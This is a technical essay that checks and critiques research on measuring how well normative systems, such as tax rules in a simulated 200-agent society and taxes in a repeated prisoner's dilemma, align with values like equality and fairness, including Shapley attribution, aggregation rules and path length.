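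At least three of the eight combinations in the table are not equilibria under the paper's definition. If α plays tit-for-tat, β's alignment with personal gain is about -0.27 + 0.53*q*, because each time β cooperates, α cooperates in the next round. β could therefore raise its alignment from -0.27 to 0.27 by switching from never cooperating to always cooperating. Montes and Sierra note that β's alignment rises with cooperation against tit-for-tat, but they list the pair as an equilibrium because, once β always defects, tit-for-tat and mostly defect lead to the same play. This makes α indifferent between the two strategies, but they are not equivalent for β, who has to consider what α would do if β behaved differently.

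Tit-for-tat with constant defection fails for the same reason when β cares about equality. The coin toss in the first round leaves one player ahead half the time, whatever β does. If both players cooperate from then on, their totals grow faster than if both defect, so the early lead becomes a smaller share of the totals. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, β would raise its alignment with equality from 0.65 to 0.74.

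The third failure is in the last line of the table, where α plays mostly cooperate and β cares about gain. Because α nearly always cooperates, β can easily exploit it. β's alignment with personal gain is 0.27 if it always cooperates, but 0.57 if it cooperates only 20% of the time. Tit-for-tat remains an equilibrium strategy in that line, since it answers each defection with another. The broad pattern of cooperation when α cares about equality and defection when α cares about gain can therefore stand, but the table understates how much that pattern depends on which strategy α uses.

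### What a tax would do to the equilibria

These results all come from one set of rules, under which a player's alignment with personal gain can be anything from -1 to 1, depending on what the two players do. Behaviour also matters more than the norms in the 2019 experiment. When α always cooperates and β chooses at random, the incremental tax raises alignment with equality by 0.0026. Without the tax, having α choose at random too would raise it by 0.031, about twelve times as much.

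Montes and Sierra suggest adding taxes, fines or bans to their game to see whether the equilibria change. The 2019 taxes are easy to test first, at least for two players who each cooperate with a fixed probability and care only about personal gain. This assumes that the score for gain still rises in proportion to the payoff. Under either tax, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection remains the equilibrium. Under the one-third tax, this equilibrium is still not Pareto optimal, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

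With the incremental tax, however, mutual defection becomes Pareto optimal. The players receive a total of 6 in a round when they act alike and 4 when they don't, so no combination of strategies can make one player better off than under mutual defection without making the other worse off. The tax solves the dilemma by the formal criterion, but it does so by removing everything the players stood to gain from cooperating.

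## Judging only the final state, in a simulated tax system

For the experiment they presented in May 2021, Montes and Sierra moved from a game for two players to a simulated society of 200 agents who pay taxes. They also began to score only the last state of each path, once for the whole society. If *f* is the state score for a value *v*, the alignment of a normative system *N* is

Algn(*N*, *v*) = the expected value of *f*(last state of a random path under *N*).

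As before, a program estimates this from simulated paths of a fixed length.

### The view of a tax authority

Montes and Sierra describe this as the view of a policy-maker who wants laws that move society towards long-term targets. They consider the switch from single agents to the whole society the bigger change, because a value is now a standard that an outside examiner applies to legislation, rather than something that belongs to an individual agent as in the 2019 proposal. The examiner has to know everybody's wealth. Montes and Sierra think this is realistic for taxes, since tax agencies in many countries already monitor income, but in other systems there may be nobody with access to the full state. They add that one might want to return to individual preferences, because participants can understand the same value differently.

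The 2022 article makes final-state scoring the general definition and gives a consequentialist argument for it. Norms make some states easier to reach than others, so the state a system ends up in depends strongly on the norms, and Montes and Sierra judge the norms by these ultimate consequences. But the earlier states are also consequences of the norms, so a consequentialist could accept this reasoning and still want to score the earlier states too.

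Montes and Sierra allow for this by offering the average or the minimum over the whole path as alternatives. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* looks for policies that maximise scores aggregated over the path, using the fair distribution of water among four villages as its example. Scoring the whole path seems right for water, which people need every day.

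### 200 agents and four norms

Each of the 200 agents starts with an amount of wealth drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten agents are evaders, who try to avoid paying tax at every step. Montes and Sierra call the number of evaders arbitrary.

Four norms govern each transition:

- **Collection** sets a tax rate for each group, as a percentage of the agent's current wealth. The tax is therefore on wealth and not on income.
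- **Redistribution** sets the share of the common fund that goes to each group, whose members split it equally. The shares must add up to 100%.
- **Detection** sets the probability of catching an evader in a given step. It may not exceed 50%, to reflect the difficulty of the job.
- **The fine** sets what a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax. Nobody pays more than they own.

The taxes and fines go into a common fund, which grows by 5% before the agents get it back. Evaders receive their share like everyone else. Twelve numbers describe a normative system in this model: five tax rates, five shares, one probability and one fine. Montes and Sierra do not say clearly whether the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax or of the evader's wealth. The hand calculations below assume the first, which fits the published results much better.

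For equality, they score a state by the Gini index of its wealth distribution:

*f*(*s*) = 1 - 2 · GI(*s*).

The index adds up the wealth gaps between all pairs of agents and divides the total by 2 · 200² · (average wealth). It can come close to 1 in a society of 200 but never exceeds 1/2 with two players, so the score formula multiplies it by 2 here and by 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. The score is 1 when all agents own the same amount and close to -1 when one agent owns everything.

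Fairness, in this model, means that tax evaders end up poor:

*f*(*s*) = 2 · (share of evaders who are in the poorest group) - 1.

The score is 1 if all ten evaders are among the poorest 40 agents and -1 if none are. The formula only works as intended when the poorest group is large enough to hold all the evaders. With 50 evaders, at most 40 could be in it, and the score could not rise above 0.6. Montes and Sierra note that one would have to change the formula in such a case.

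### The best norms for each value

A search program then looked for the twelve numbers that give the highest alignment after ten transitions, once for each value. These are the best systems it found, with rates and shares listed from the poorest group to the richest:

| | Best for equality | Best for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
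| Detection | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An alignment of 0.95 with equality corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.025, which is very close to perfect equality but easier to achieve than it sounds. If all groups paid 27% and received equal shares, any two honest agents would get the same payout, and the gap in their wealth would shrink by 27% in every step. After ten steps, only 4% of the gap would remain.

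Evaders do well under these norms. In the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, the final distribution of wealth is very narrow, but most of the evaders are among the richest agents. This barely lowers the equality score, because ten agents who are somewhat richer than the other 190 add little to the Gini index.

An alignment of 0.93 with fairness means that on average 96.5% of the evaders finish in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra note that neither the detection rate nor the fine is particularly large. They think the norms work by taking a lot of money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders end up, and giving it to the middle, where nearly everyone is honest.

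Detection probably matters more than that explanation suggests. A rate of 45% is close to the permitted maximum, and only about one evader in 400 would get through ten steps without being caught. One detection is also enough to take all of a rich evader's wealth. In the fourth group, the tax of 72% plus a fine of 56% of that tax comes to 112% of the evader's wealth, and in the richest group the total is 103%. The evader then drops into the poorest group, which receives 2% of the fund, and has almost no way of climbing out.

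The norms that keep the evaders poor also keep many honest agents poor, and this does not lower the fairness score. By a rough calculation from the published rates, each member of the poorest group receives about 3 from the fund in the first step, while each member of the middle group receives about 59. An honest agent who starts with 90 pays 59, gets back 13 and is left with about 43. Montes and Sierra report that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so it always includes at least 30 honest agents.

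Both systems therefore achieve what their formulas measure, but they also have other effects. A designer who reads only the two alignments would miss these effects. If the designer responds by adding a fifth norm, such as a minimum payment to honest agents, the whole search has to start again. Montes (2023) acknowledges this as a major limitation in the doctoral thesis *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*.

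Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, reuse the tax society and both scores, and search for norms that serve several values at once. One of their systems reaches 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality, and they conclude that their method does better than the separate searches of 2021. The results aren't directly comparable, because their system catches 92% of evaders, although they state the same 50% limit as in 2021, and they vary the number of evaders at random. The system's five shares of the fund also add up to 276%, so taken literally, it pays out almost three times what it collects.

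### What the society scores without any norms

The alignments of 0.95 and 0.93 measure where the society ends up. To know how much the norms contributed, we need to know where it would have been without them. Montes and Sierra use a baseline, a setting of the same norms under which the initial state never changes. Here the baseline sets the tax rates, detection and fine to zero and gives each group a fifth of the fund, which is always empty. Its alignment is therefore the score of the initial state, which they report as 0.34 for equality and -0.59 for fairness.

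Both numbers follow from how the simulation begins. If two agents draw their wealth at random between 0 and 100, the average gap between them is a third of the range, or 33.3. Average wealth is 50, so the Gini index is about 33.3 / (2 · 50) = 1/3, and the equality score is 1 - 2/3 = 0.33. In a society of 200, the index is slightly lower because the average also includes each agent's zero gap with itself. The score is then about 0.336, which rounds to the reported 0.34.

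Evaders are at first no richer or poorer than anyone else, so one in five of them belongs to the poorest fifth. The fairness score is therefore 2 · 0.2 - 1 = -0.6. Chance can explain the small difference from the reported -0.59.

So a society in which nobody has done anything is already positively aligned with equality and strongly misaligned with fairness. Both signs depend on where the designer put the zero, not on any norm. Equality is zero at a Gini index of 0.5, and fairness is zero when half the evaders are in the poorest group. In the water example, equality is 1 minus the Gini index, without the factor of 2. On that scale the same initial society would get 0.67, and no society could get a negative score.

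Relative alignment, which Sierra and colleagues defined as the difference between two alignments, removes this problem. Relative to the baseline, the best norms for equality achieve 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61, and the best norms for fairness achieve 0.93 − (−0.59) = 1.52. A constant added to the scale cancels out in the subtraction, and a change of unit multiplies all relative alignments by the same factor. Because the baseline stays in the initial state, relative alignment is also the expected change in the score over the whole path. Dividing 0.61 by the ten transitions gives an average change of 0.061 per step. The 2019 formula would give the same result if preferences were defined as changes in score, before any halving to keep them within bounds.

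The two gains still can't be compared directly, because fairness gained more mostly by starting further below its maximum. Equality could rise by at most 0.66 from its baseline and fairness by 1.59, and both searches achieved more than nine tenths of the possible increase.

In one case the baseline reverses a published conclusion. Montes and Sierra also computed the fairness score of the best norms for equality, which was -0.28, and in 2021 they concluded that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness. But the society started at -0.59, so the equality norms improved fairness by 0.31. The share of evaders in the poorest group rose from 20% at the start to 36% at the end.

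This seems hard to square with a plot in which most evaders are the richest agents. The explanation is probably that evaders keep moving between the top and the bottom. Suppose that near the end honest agents own about 55 each and an evader owns 65. If the evader is caught, the tax of 27% and the fine come to 43% of that, or 28. With about 10 back from the fund, the evader has roughly 47 left, which in such a narrow distribution means a place in the poorest group. One undetected step later, the evader has paid nothing, has received another 15 and is ahead of the honest agents again. The norms catch 44% of evaders in each step, and those who had been free for several steps can afford to be caught without falling to the bottom, so a figure of 36% is about what one would expect. (If the fine were 61% of the evader's wealth, a caught evader would need around three free steps to recover, and some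 80% of evaders would be in the poorest group at any time.)

Whether an evader counts as punished under these norms thus depends largely on the last step. An evader who was among the richest for nine steps and caught in the tenth counts in favour of fairness, and one with the opposite history counts against it. Averaging over many runs gives a stable number, but it still measures only the final state.

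### Dividing the credit among the norms

Relative alignment gives one figure for all four norms together. To measure what each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing the gains from a joint effort among the players. Here the norms are the players and alignment is the gain.

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the norms to their optimal settings one at a time, recording how much the alignment changes with each. The result depends on the order. A fine changes nothing if nobody is ever caught, so it gets no credit when it comes before detection. The Shapley value of a norm is its average contribution over all possible orders, of which there are 24 for four norms. As a formula, for norm *i* in a system *N* of *k* norms,

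φᵢ = Σ [|*M*|! (*k* - |*M*| - 1)! / *k*!] · [Algn(*M* with *i*) - Algn(*M*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *M* of the other norms, |*M*| is the number of norms in the set, and every norm outside the set stays at its baseline setting. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the norms in *M* come before *i*.

The Shapley values of all the norms add up to the relative alignment of the system, a property called efficiency. In any single order, the first norm contributes Algn(first) - Algn(baseline), the second contributes Algn(first two) - Algn(first), and so on. In the sum, every intermediate alignment appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves Algn(all four) - Algn(baseline). This total is the same for every order, so the Shapley values, which are averages over the orders, also add up to it.

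The values do not add up to the alignment itself unless the baseline scores 0. Montes and Sierra considered looking for a baseline that scores 0, but they did not know whether one always exists and expected its settings to be hard to interpret. They preferred to divide up the progress from the initial state.

They report the following values, including those for a combined goal that multiplies the two scores (with an exception when both are negative):

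| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the printed values | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Best alignment minus baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Collection gets nearly all the credit for equality, and redistribution almost none. Montes and Sierra inferred in 2021 that the Gini index falls when the taxes are collected, and that paying the money back in roughly equal portions shifts the distribution without narrowing it. But the Gini index measures gaps relative to average wealth. If everyone pays 27%, the gaps and the average both fall by 27% and the index doesn't change. The equal payout lowers the index because it raises the average without changing the gaps.

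Redistribution gets so little credit because the baseline also gives each group a fifth of the fund, so "removing" the redistribution norm leaves equal payouts in force. The 0.03 is the effect of changing from equal shares to shares of 20, 22, 19, 26 and 13%. The much larger effect of handing the money back equally is credited to collection.

The definition does not require this baseline. With tax rates of zero the fund is empty, so the initial state stays the same however the fund is divided. A baseline that assigns the whole fund to the richest group meets the requirement just as well, but it can change each norm's Shapley value. In a simpler society with no evaders, a 27% tax for everyone and equal shares, the equality score after ten steps is about 0.64 above the initial one. If the baseline has equal shares, the Shapley value of collection is 0.64 and that of redistribution is 0. If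 the baseline gives everything to the richest group, collection on its own would lower the score by about 0.90. Its Shapley value is then (-0.90 + 0.64)/2 = -0.13, and that of redistribution is 0.77, so the sum is still 0.64.

Other systems may have no natural baseline. Montes and Sierra give no general method for finding one, and they relied on intuition for the tax model, where nothing happens except taxation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players earn money in every round, so only a 100% tax keeps them at (0, 0). If that were the baseline, removing a tax would mean setting it to 100%.

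The values for fairness are also easy to misread, though they look more balanced. Collection has the lowest value, 0.19, but the other three norms have no effect without it. If nobody owes tax, the fund is empty, there is nothing to evade, and the fine is a percentage of zero. Removing collection from the full system would eliminate the entire gain of 1.52.

Collection has a low value for fairness because taxes help evaders who aren't caught, since they pay nothing and still receive their share of the fund. The size of this effect can be calculated from the published values. Given which norms have no effect without which others, the formula implies that the value of collection minus that of detection equals the effect of introducing taxes without detection, averaged over the equal and the optimal shares. For fairness this is 0.19 - 0.46 = -0.27, so taxes alone lower the alignment. For equality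 it is 0.50 - 0.07 = 0.43, so taxes alone achieve most of the 0.61. Consistent with this, Montes and Sierra found in a separate check that adding a norm sometimes lowers the alignment in the best system for fairness but never in the best system for equality.

The printed values for the combined goal add up to 0.83, but the appendix of the 2022 article gives their sum as 0.88, as efficiency requires. Rounding four numbers to two decimals can shift the sum by at most 0.02, so at least one value must be wrong, and the article doesn't show which. The baseline of -0.22 for this goal also looks slightly off. Who evades is independent of the initial distribution of wealth, so the expected product of the two scores is 0.336 · (-0.6), or about -0.20.

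Montes and Sierra were surprised that collection had a value of exactly zero here. If the missing 0.05 belongs to collection, the zero is a misprint. But even if the zero is correct, the society still needs taxes. With only the other three norms, it would stay in its initial state and lose the whole gain of 0.88. Collection can still average zero because taxes sometimes raise the combined score and sometimes lower it.

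## Combining several values and several agents

The tax norms described so far each served one value. A designer usually cares about several, and the people who live under the norms may weigh them differently. Sierra and colleagues addressed both cases in 2019, asking what an agent should prefer overall if a transition promotes security more than privacy, and what two agents should prefer together if each has its own view about security.

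### Values first or agents first

The starting point is a table with one score for each agent and each value. The 2019 paper gives two routes from this table to a single number. On the first route, a function *p* combines each agent's scores for the different values, and a function *f* then combines the agents. On the second, *q* combines the agents' scores for each value, and *g* then combines the values:

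values first: *f*(*p*(α's scores), *p*(β's scores), …)

agents first: *g*(*q*(scores for security), *q*(scores for privacy), …)

With plain averages, combining across values first or across agents first gives the same result, the mean of all the scores. Sierra and colleagues warn that with other functions the order can matter. Suppose α scores a transition at 0.6 for security and -0.2 for privacy, and β scores it at -0.2 and 0.6. If each agent counts only its lower score and the group then averages, the result is -0.2, so the transition counts as bad. If the group averages each value first and then takes the lower average, the result is 0.2, so the transition counts as good. The results differ because averaging first lets one agent's gain in each value offset the other's loss before the lower score is chosen.

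The two routes agree again if the minimum is used at both stages, since the result is then the lowest score in the table. In a footnote, Sierra and colleagues say that other kinds of average would agree too. This is true of weighted averages if everyone uses the same weights, but not of the median:

| | Security | Privacy | Equality | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| β | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
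| γ | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | |

The median of the last column is 0.5, and the median of the last row is -0.5.

Even with ordinary averages, the order of combination can change the result when agents have different priorities, as is expected in the 2019 paper. If α in the first example cares only about security and β only about privacy, each agent scores the transition at 0.6 overall, and so does the group. Combining over agents first instead gives each value a group score of 0.2, so the overall score is 0.2 whatever the weights. That order loses the information about which agent cares about which value, so a designer who wants to respect people's own priorities has to combine over values first.

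Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of functions to future work. They suggest looking for the function that gives the group the highest alignment, but this would favour functions that inflate the score. For example, a function that returns the highest score in the table would always give an alignment at least as high as any average.

### Compromises between people

Later work treats the choice of rule as an ethical one. *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support* (Lera Leri, 2024) describes a method for combining many people's values into one consensus, with a setting that runs from utilitarian to egalitarian. In an example from *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), four friends rate how safe it is to travel by private car on a scale from 1 to 7, and answer 7, 3, 3 and 1. For these ratings alone, the utilitarian setting picks 3,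 because it has the smallest total distance from the answers. The egalitarian setting picks 4, which none of the friends chose, because it makes the largest distance from any answer as small as possible.

A single consensus may represent nobody, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues look for several. In their method, agents state how far they will concede, and those with similar values form groups that each reach their own agreement. The researchers report much higher individual utilities than with a single consensus. Part of this improvement follows from the definition of utility, which measures how close an agreement is to the agent's own values, so an agent alone in a group would have perfect utility. Separate agreements are also of little use for a tax code, because it has to apply to everyone.

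Another way to compromise is to multiply people's benefits instead of adding them. If two groups gain 9 and 1 under one plan and 4 and 4 under another (invented numbers), the first plan has the higher sum, 10 to 8, and the second has the higher product, 16 to 9. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared the two rules and found that people strongly preferred the compromises with the highest product. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that the average can be high even when the value for one party is low. It defines its family of welfare rules, which includes the product, only for positive numbers. Alignment scores can be negative, which is a problem for the rule that Montes and Sierra chose.

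### Multiplying equality by fairness

In their 2022 article, Montes and Sierra combine the equality score *e* and the fairness score *f* of the taxed society by multiplying them:

*F* = *e* · *f*, or -*e* · *f* if both scores are negative.

They call this a demanding rule, because *F* is high only if alignment with both values is high. The exception prevents two negative scores from producing a positive one, since -0.5 times -0.5 would otherwise count as 0.25.

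Even with the exception, *F* can fall when one value improves and the other stays the same. If equality stays at -0.1 and fairness rises from -0.1 to 0.9, for example, *F* falls from -0.01 to -0.09. For any fixed negative level of equality, *F* is highest when fairness is 0, which here means that half the evaders are in the poorest group. *F* is also the same for complete fairness as for complete unfairness at that level of equality.

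In the published experiment, the norms that are best for equality raise both scores above the baseline, from 0.34 to 0.95 for equality and from -0.59 to -0.28 for fairness, but they lower the combined score from -0.22 to -0.26. Because fairness is still negative, the large gain in equality makes the combined score more negative.

The product works better when both scores are positive, because improving either one then raises it. The search found norms with positive scores for both values, 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, and a combined score of 0.66. But even among positive scores, the ranking depends on which level of a value the designer scores as zero. Suppose norm A scores 0.2 for equality and 0.8 for fairness, and norm B scores 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.16 and 0.20, so B is better. If equality is instead measured as 1 minus the Gini index, as in the example of the four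 villages sharing water, the equality scores become 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. The products are then 0.48 and 0.35, so A is better.

A designer could rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying, so that raising one score never lowers the product. The product would still depend on what the designer chooses to count as 0.

### Combining before or after averaging

Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores at the end of each path and then average over paths. This can give a different result from averaging each value's scores first and multiplying the two alignments. Suppose half the paths end with a score of 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half with the reverse. Both alignments are 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But the product of the scores is 0 on every path, so the average product is 0. If half the paths instead end with 1 for both values and half with 0 for both,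 the alignments are still 0.5, but the average product is 0.5.

Multiplying on each path therefore rewards norms that serve both values on the same paths. Leaving aside the exception for two negative scores, the difference is the covariance of the two scores, which is positive if they tend to be high together:

average of (*e* · *f*) = (average of *e*) · (average of *f*) + covariance of *e* and *f*.

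For the norms that are best for the product, multiplying the two finished alignments gives 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62, while the reported combined alignment is 0.66. Taken at face value, the difference means that the runs that ended more equal were also fairer.

The gap looks too large for that to explain all of it. If each of the ten evaders independently had a 94% chance of ending up in the poorest group, fairness would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Equality would then need a standard deviation of at least 0.23 to produce the gap, which is large for an index calculated over 200 agents. For the other three sets of norms in the article, the gap is at most about 0.01. The search also picked 0.66 as the highest of many noisy estimates, and such a maximum tends to be too high.

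Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same choice when a program has several objectives. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the order makes no difference for linear rules, such as a weighted average, but can change which behaviour is best under other rules. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), a user who goes through the process only once should combine the objectives on each run before averaging, while one who benefits from many runs should average first. A society has only one history, so combining first, as Montes and Sierra do, suits their example. The host of a marketplace that holds thousands of similar auctions might reasonably prefer to average first.

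### Looking after the worse-served value

Montes and Sierra also propose a way to compare values without multiplying them. Several values are **compatible to degree *d*** under a normative system if the system's alignment with each of them is at least *d*. The highest such *d* is the alignment of the worst-served value. A search can then look for the norms that make this number as high as possible, which Montes and Sierra call the compatibility maximising normative system. These are the results for the tax society:

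| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Combined score | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 | -0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The relationship between the two values is asymmetric. Norms chosen for fairness alone raise equality from its initial 0.34 to 0.60, although the fairness formula does not depend on how wealth is spread. Norms chosen for equality also raise fairness, but only to -0.28, so Montes and Sierra call the two values very incompatible under those norms.

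Montes and Sierra remark that the last set of norms promotes both values equally, although the search did not require this. One would expect this result, because if one value were ahead and the designer could give up a little of it to help the other, the lower score would rise and the search would continue.

Equality and fairness both score 0.74, but nothing in their definitions makes these results equally good. An equality of 0.74 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.13, and a fairness of 0.74 means that 87% of the evaders are in the poorest group. From the initial state, equality rose by about 61% of its maximum possible increase and fairness by about 84%.

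Compared with the norms chosen for the product, the compromise also raises alignment with equality by only 0.03 while lowering alignment with fairness by 0.14. Its average alignment with the two values is lower than that of either the product norms or the fairness norms. Montes and Sierra grant that one could argue it is not much of an improvement over using the product.

Compatibility compares alignments that are already averaged over paths, so it can miss a value that does badly on individual paths. In the earlier example, where each path ends with 1 for one value and 0 for the other, the degree of compatibility is 0.5, although one of the two values gets 0 on every path. Montes and Sierra point out that taking the minimum on each path would be a different search. The average of those minimums cannot exceed the degree of compatibility, so 0.74 is an upper limit on the average score of whichever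 value does worse on each path.

The table does not show what happens to the people. By a rough calculation that ignores evasion, in the first step the compromise norms raise the average wealth of the poorest group from 10 to about 14 and that of the second-poorest from 30 to about 63, while the richest group's falls from 90 to about 50. In the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, the agents end up in two clusters, one above and one below a wealth of 50, with all the evaders in the poorer one. Honest agents who start out poor thus gain far less than those just above them, much as they do under the fairness norms. The product norms treat the poorest group similarly, giving it only 2% of the fund.

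### Keeping the values apart

Riad and colleagues avoid combining the values during the search. Their program treats each value as a separate objective and looks for the Pareto set, the normative systems that are Pareto optimal across values instead of agents. In any pair of the four systems in the table above, one does better on equality and the other on fairness, so Pareto optimality gives no basis for choosing between them. It only rules out a system when another does at least as well on every value and better on at least one.

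They also give different groups different values. The government wants equality, and the middle wealth group wants fairness. The richest group wants as large a share of total wealth as possible, the fourth group wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. In a first version of the paper, from May 2023, Riad and colleagues show what happens when the designer picks the best available system for one value:

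| Value put first | Equality | Richest group's share of wealth | Tax rate for the poorest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 20% | 1% |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Richest group's wealth | -0.60 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Fourth group's gain | -0.49 | 86% | 0% |
| Low tax for the poorest | -0.23 | 65% | 0% |

(The fairness scores in this version go up to 7, although the formula should stop at 1, so they are left out here.)

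The table shows conflicts that a single number would hide. It also shows how little the poorest group gains from the value assigned to it, a low tax rate for itself. When that value comes first, the group pays no tax, but the richest group owns 65% of all wealth. If equality comes first instead, the poorest group pays only 1% tax and ends up with about as much as everyone else.

Someone still has to choose a system from the Pareto set. In the October 2023 version, the agents choose by voting. Each agent randomly picks one of the norms' parameters and votes for the system in which that parameter is highest, so the votes don't depend on the agents' values. Taken literally, this means that an agent who picks the tax rate votes for the highest tax on its own group.

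The winning system scores 0.80 for fairness and 0.76 for equality. It taxes the poorest group at 71%, while the other groups pay between 12% and 44%, so the poorest group's own value scores only 0.29. That figure may overstate the harm, because the same group receives the largest share of the fund. This system breaks the paper's limits too, with shares that add up to 372% and a detection rate of 96%, so it is hard to say more.

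Riad and colleagues present their method as an advance on work that could handle only one value per search. That describes the 2021 paper they compare it with, but the 2022 article had already searched for norms that serve both equality and fairness. Their comparison also lists the fairness score of the 2021 equality norms as 0 instead of -0.28. With this error, the 2021 norms appear to match one of the new systems on fairness and beat it on equality, by 0.95 to 0.93. With the correct figure, the new system is better for fairness.

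Riad and colleagues deliberately gave the second-poorest group no value of its own in either version, to see how other people's values would affect it. In the winning system it pays the lowest tax rate but receives by far the smallest share of the fund, and none of the five scores measures whether its members end up better or worse off.

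## How the length of the paths affects the result

The 2019 definition averages over all paths in the normative world, but the experiments use only paths of 10 transitions. Sierra and colleagues describe a limit on path length as useful "especially in infinite state spaces", but in many worlds alignment is undefined until someone chooses a length.

### Why the definition needs a length

The 2019 average is undefined when a world has infinitely many paths. In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra try to avoid the problem by considering all paths to be finite, but a world with a cycle still contains infinitely many finite paths. For example, the safe car of Barez and Torr can stay safe for any number of steps. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no cycles, but it also has infinitely many paths because the players can always play another round.

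The 2022 definition has a similar problem, because "a random path" has no clear meaning until we know how likely each length is, and infinitely many lengths cannot all have the same probability.

The choice of path length matters even when the paths are long, because lengthening them changes the number being estimated. Simulating more paths, by contrast, brings the estimate closer to one fixed number. With a change form and bounded state scores, the average tends to 0 for every norm as the paths grow, so the limit can't be used to distinguish a good norm from a bad one. The path length is therefore part of the designer's question, which is how well a norm serves a value over the next *l* steps.

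Some systems, such as a car trip or an auction, come to an end, and that sets the length of the paths. A society that pays taxes has no such endpoint, and the papers give little reason for stopping at 10 transitions. The 2019 paper states the number without comment. The 2020 paper calls a fixed length "advisable" and explains that 10 is the number of rounds in the game, but Montes and Sierra also chose the number of rounds. For the tax society, they fix the length "for convenience" in 2021, and in 2022 they cite computational convenience and list the 10 in an appendix, among the settings of their search program. Riad and colleagues also use 10 without giving a reason. None of these papers specifies how much time a transition represents, so the 10 transitions in the tax society could cover ten months or ten years.

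### Longer paths, smaller numbers

When the measure scores each step by the change in a value from one state to the next, the intermediate scores cancel, and alignment is the expected change from the first state to the last divided by the number of steps, *l*. Relative inequality always lies between 0 and 1, so alignment with respect to it over ten rounds must lie between -0.1 and 0.1, however good or bad the norm is. Alignment can cover the whole scale from -1 to 1 only when the path has one step.

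Alignment scores from paths of different lengths are not comparable. In the taxed prisoner's dilemma where α always cooperates and β plays at random, the incremental tax has an alignment with equality of -0.056 over ten rounds, while the game without a tax has an alignment of -0.054 over eleven. The untaxed game therefore appears better aligned, although the taxed game scores higher whenever both games have the same number of rounds and more than one.

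The two definitions of alignment can even move in opposite directions as the paths get longer. Take the tax society without its evaders, and let everyone pay 27% of their wealth and receive an equal share of the fund. The equality score starts at 0.34 and then develops as follows (these are hand calculations, with changes not halved to fit the bounds on preferences):

| Path length | Final score | Average change per transition |
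|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.033 |

Lengthening the paths from ten transitions to twenty cuts the average change per transition by about half. The last ten transitions add almost no improvement, so nearly the same total improvement is divided by twice as many transitions.

With other preference functions, the average need not shrink as paths get longer. The average of a level form approaches the long-run average score of the states, if there is one. The step-payoff form gives the same expected result at every length when the players cooperate with fixed probabilities. The average of a change form need not shrink either if its state score has no upper limit. For example, if wealth grows by 3% a year and the state score is its logarithm, the average change is the same over five years as over fifty. The sums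 that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use can instead keep growing as long as the path continues.

Splitting a step into two transitions, as with the payday, has the same effect as lengthening the path. If collection and repayment were separate transitions in the tax society, ten rounds of taxation would take 20 transitions instead of 10. The average change would drop from 0.064 to 0.032, while the final score would stay at 0.98.

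Scoring the final state therefore solves the problem of step size, provided that the path still covers the same amount of time. If a designer splits every transition in two but leaves the path length at 10, the simulation stops after five rounds of taxation, when the score is only 0.87. For a change form, a simple remedy is to divide by elapsed time instead of the number of transitions. This gives the improvement per year, which doesn't depend on how many steps the model uses for a year.

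### A deadline for the norms

Even when all norms run for the same number of steps, that number can affect how they compare. These are the alignments with equality for the same pairing in the taxed prisoner's dilemma, scored with the change form:

| Rounds | No tax | Incremental tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.5000 | -0.5000 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.2750 | -0.2679 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | -0.0590 | -0.0564 | 0.0026 |
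| 100 | -0.0060 | -0.0057 | 0.0003 |

After one round, the players either have the same amount or one of them has everything, and this stays true when a tax reduces the gains. The tax first makes a difference in the second round. If β has defected once by then, the totals are 6 and 15 without the tax and 3 and 7 with it, so the tax lowers relative inequality from 0.600 to 0.571.

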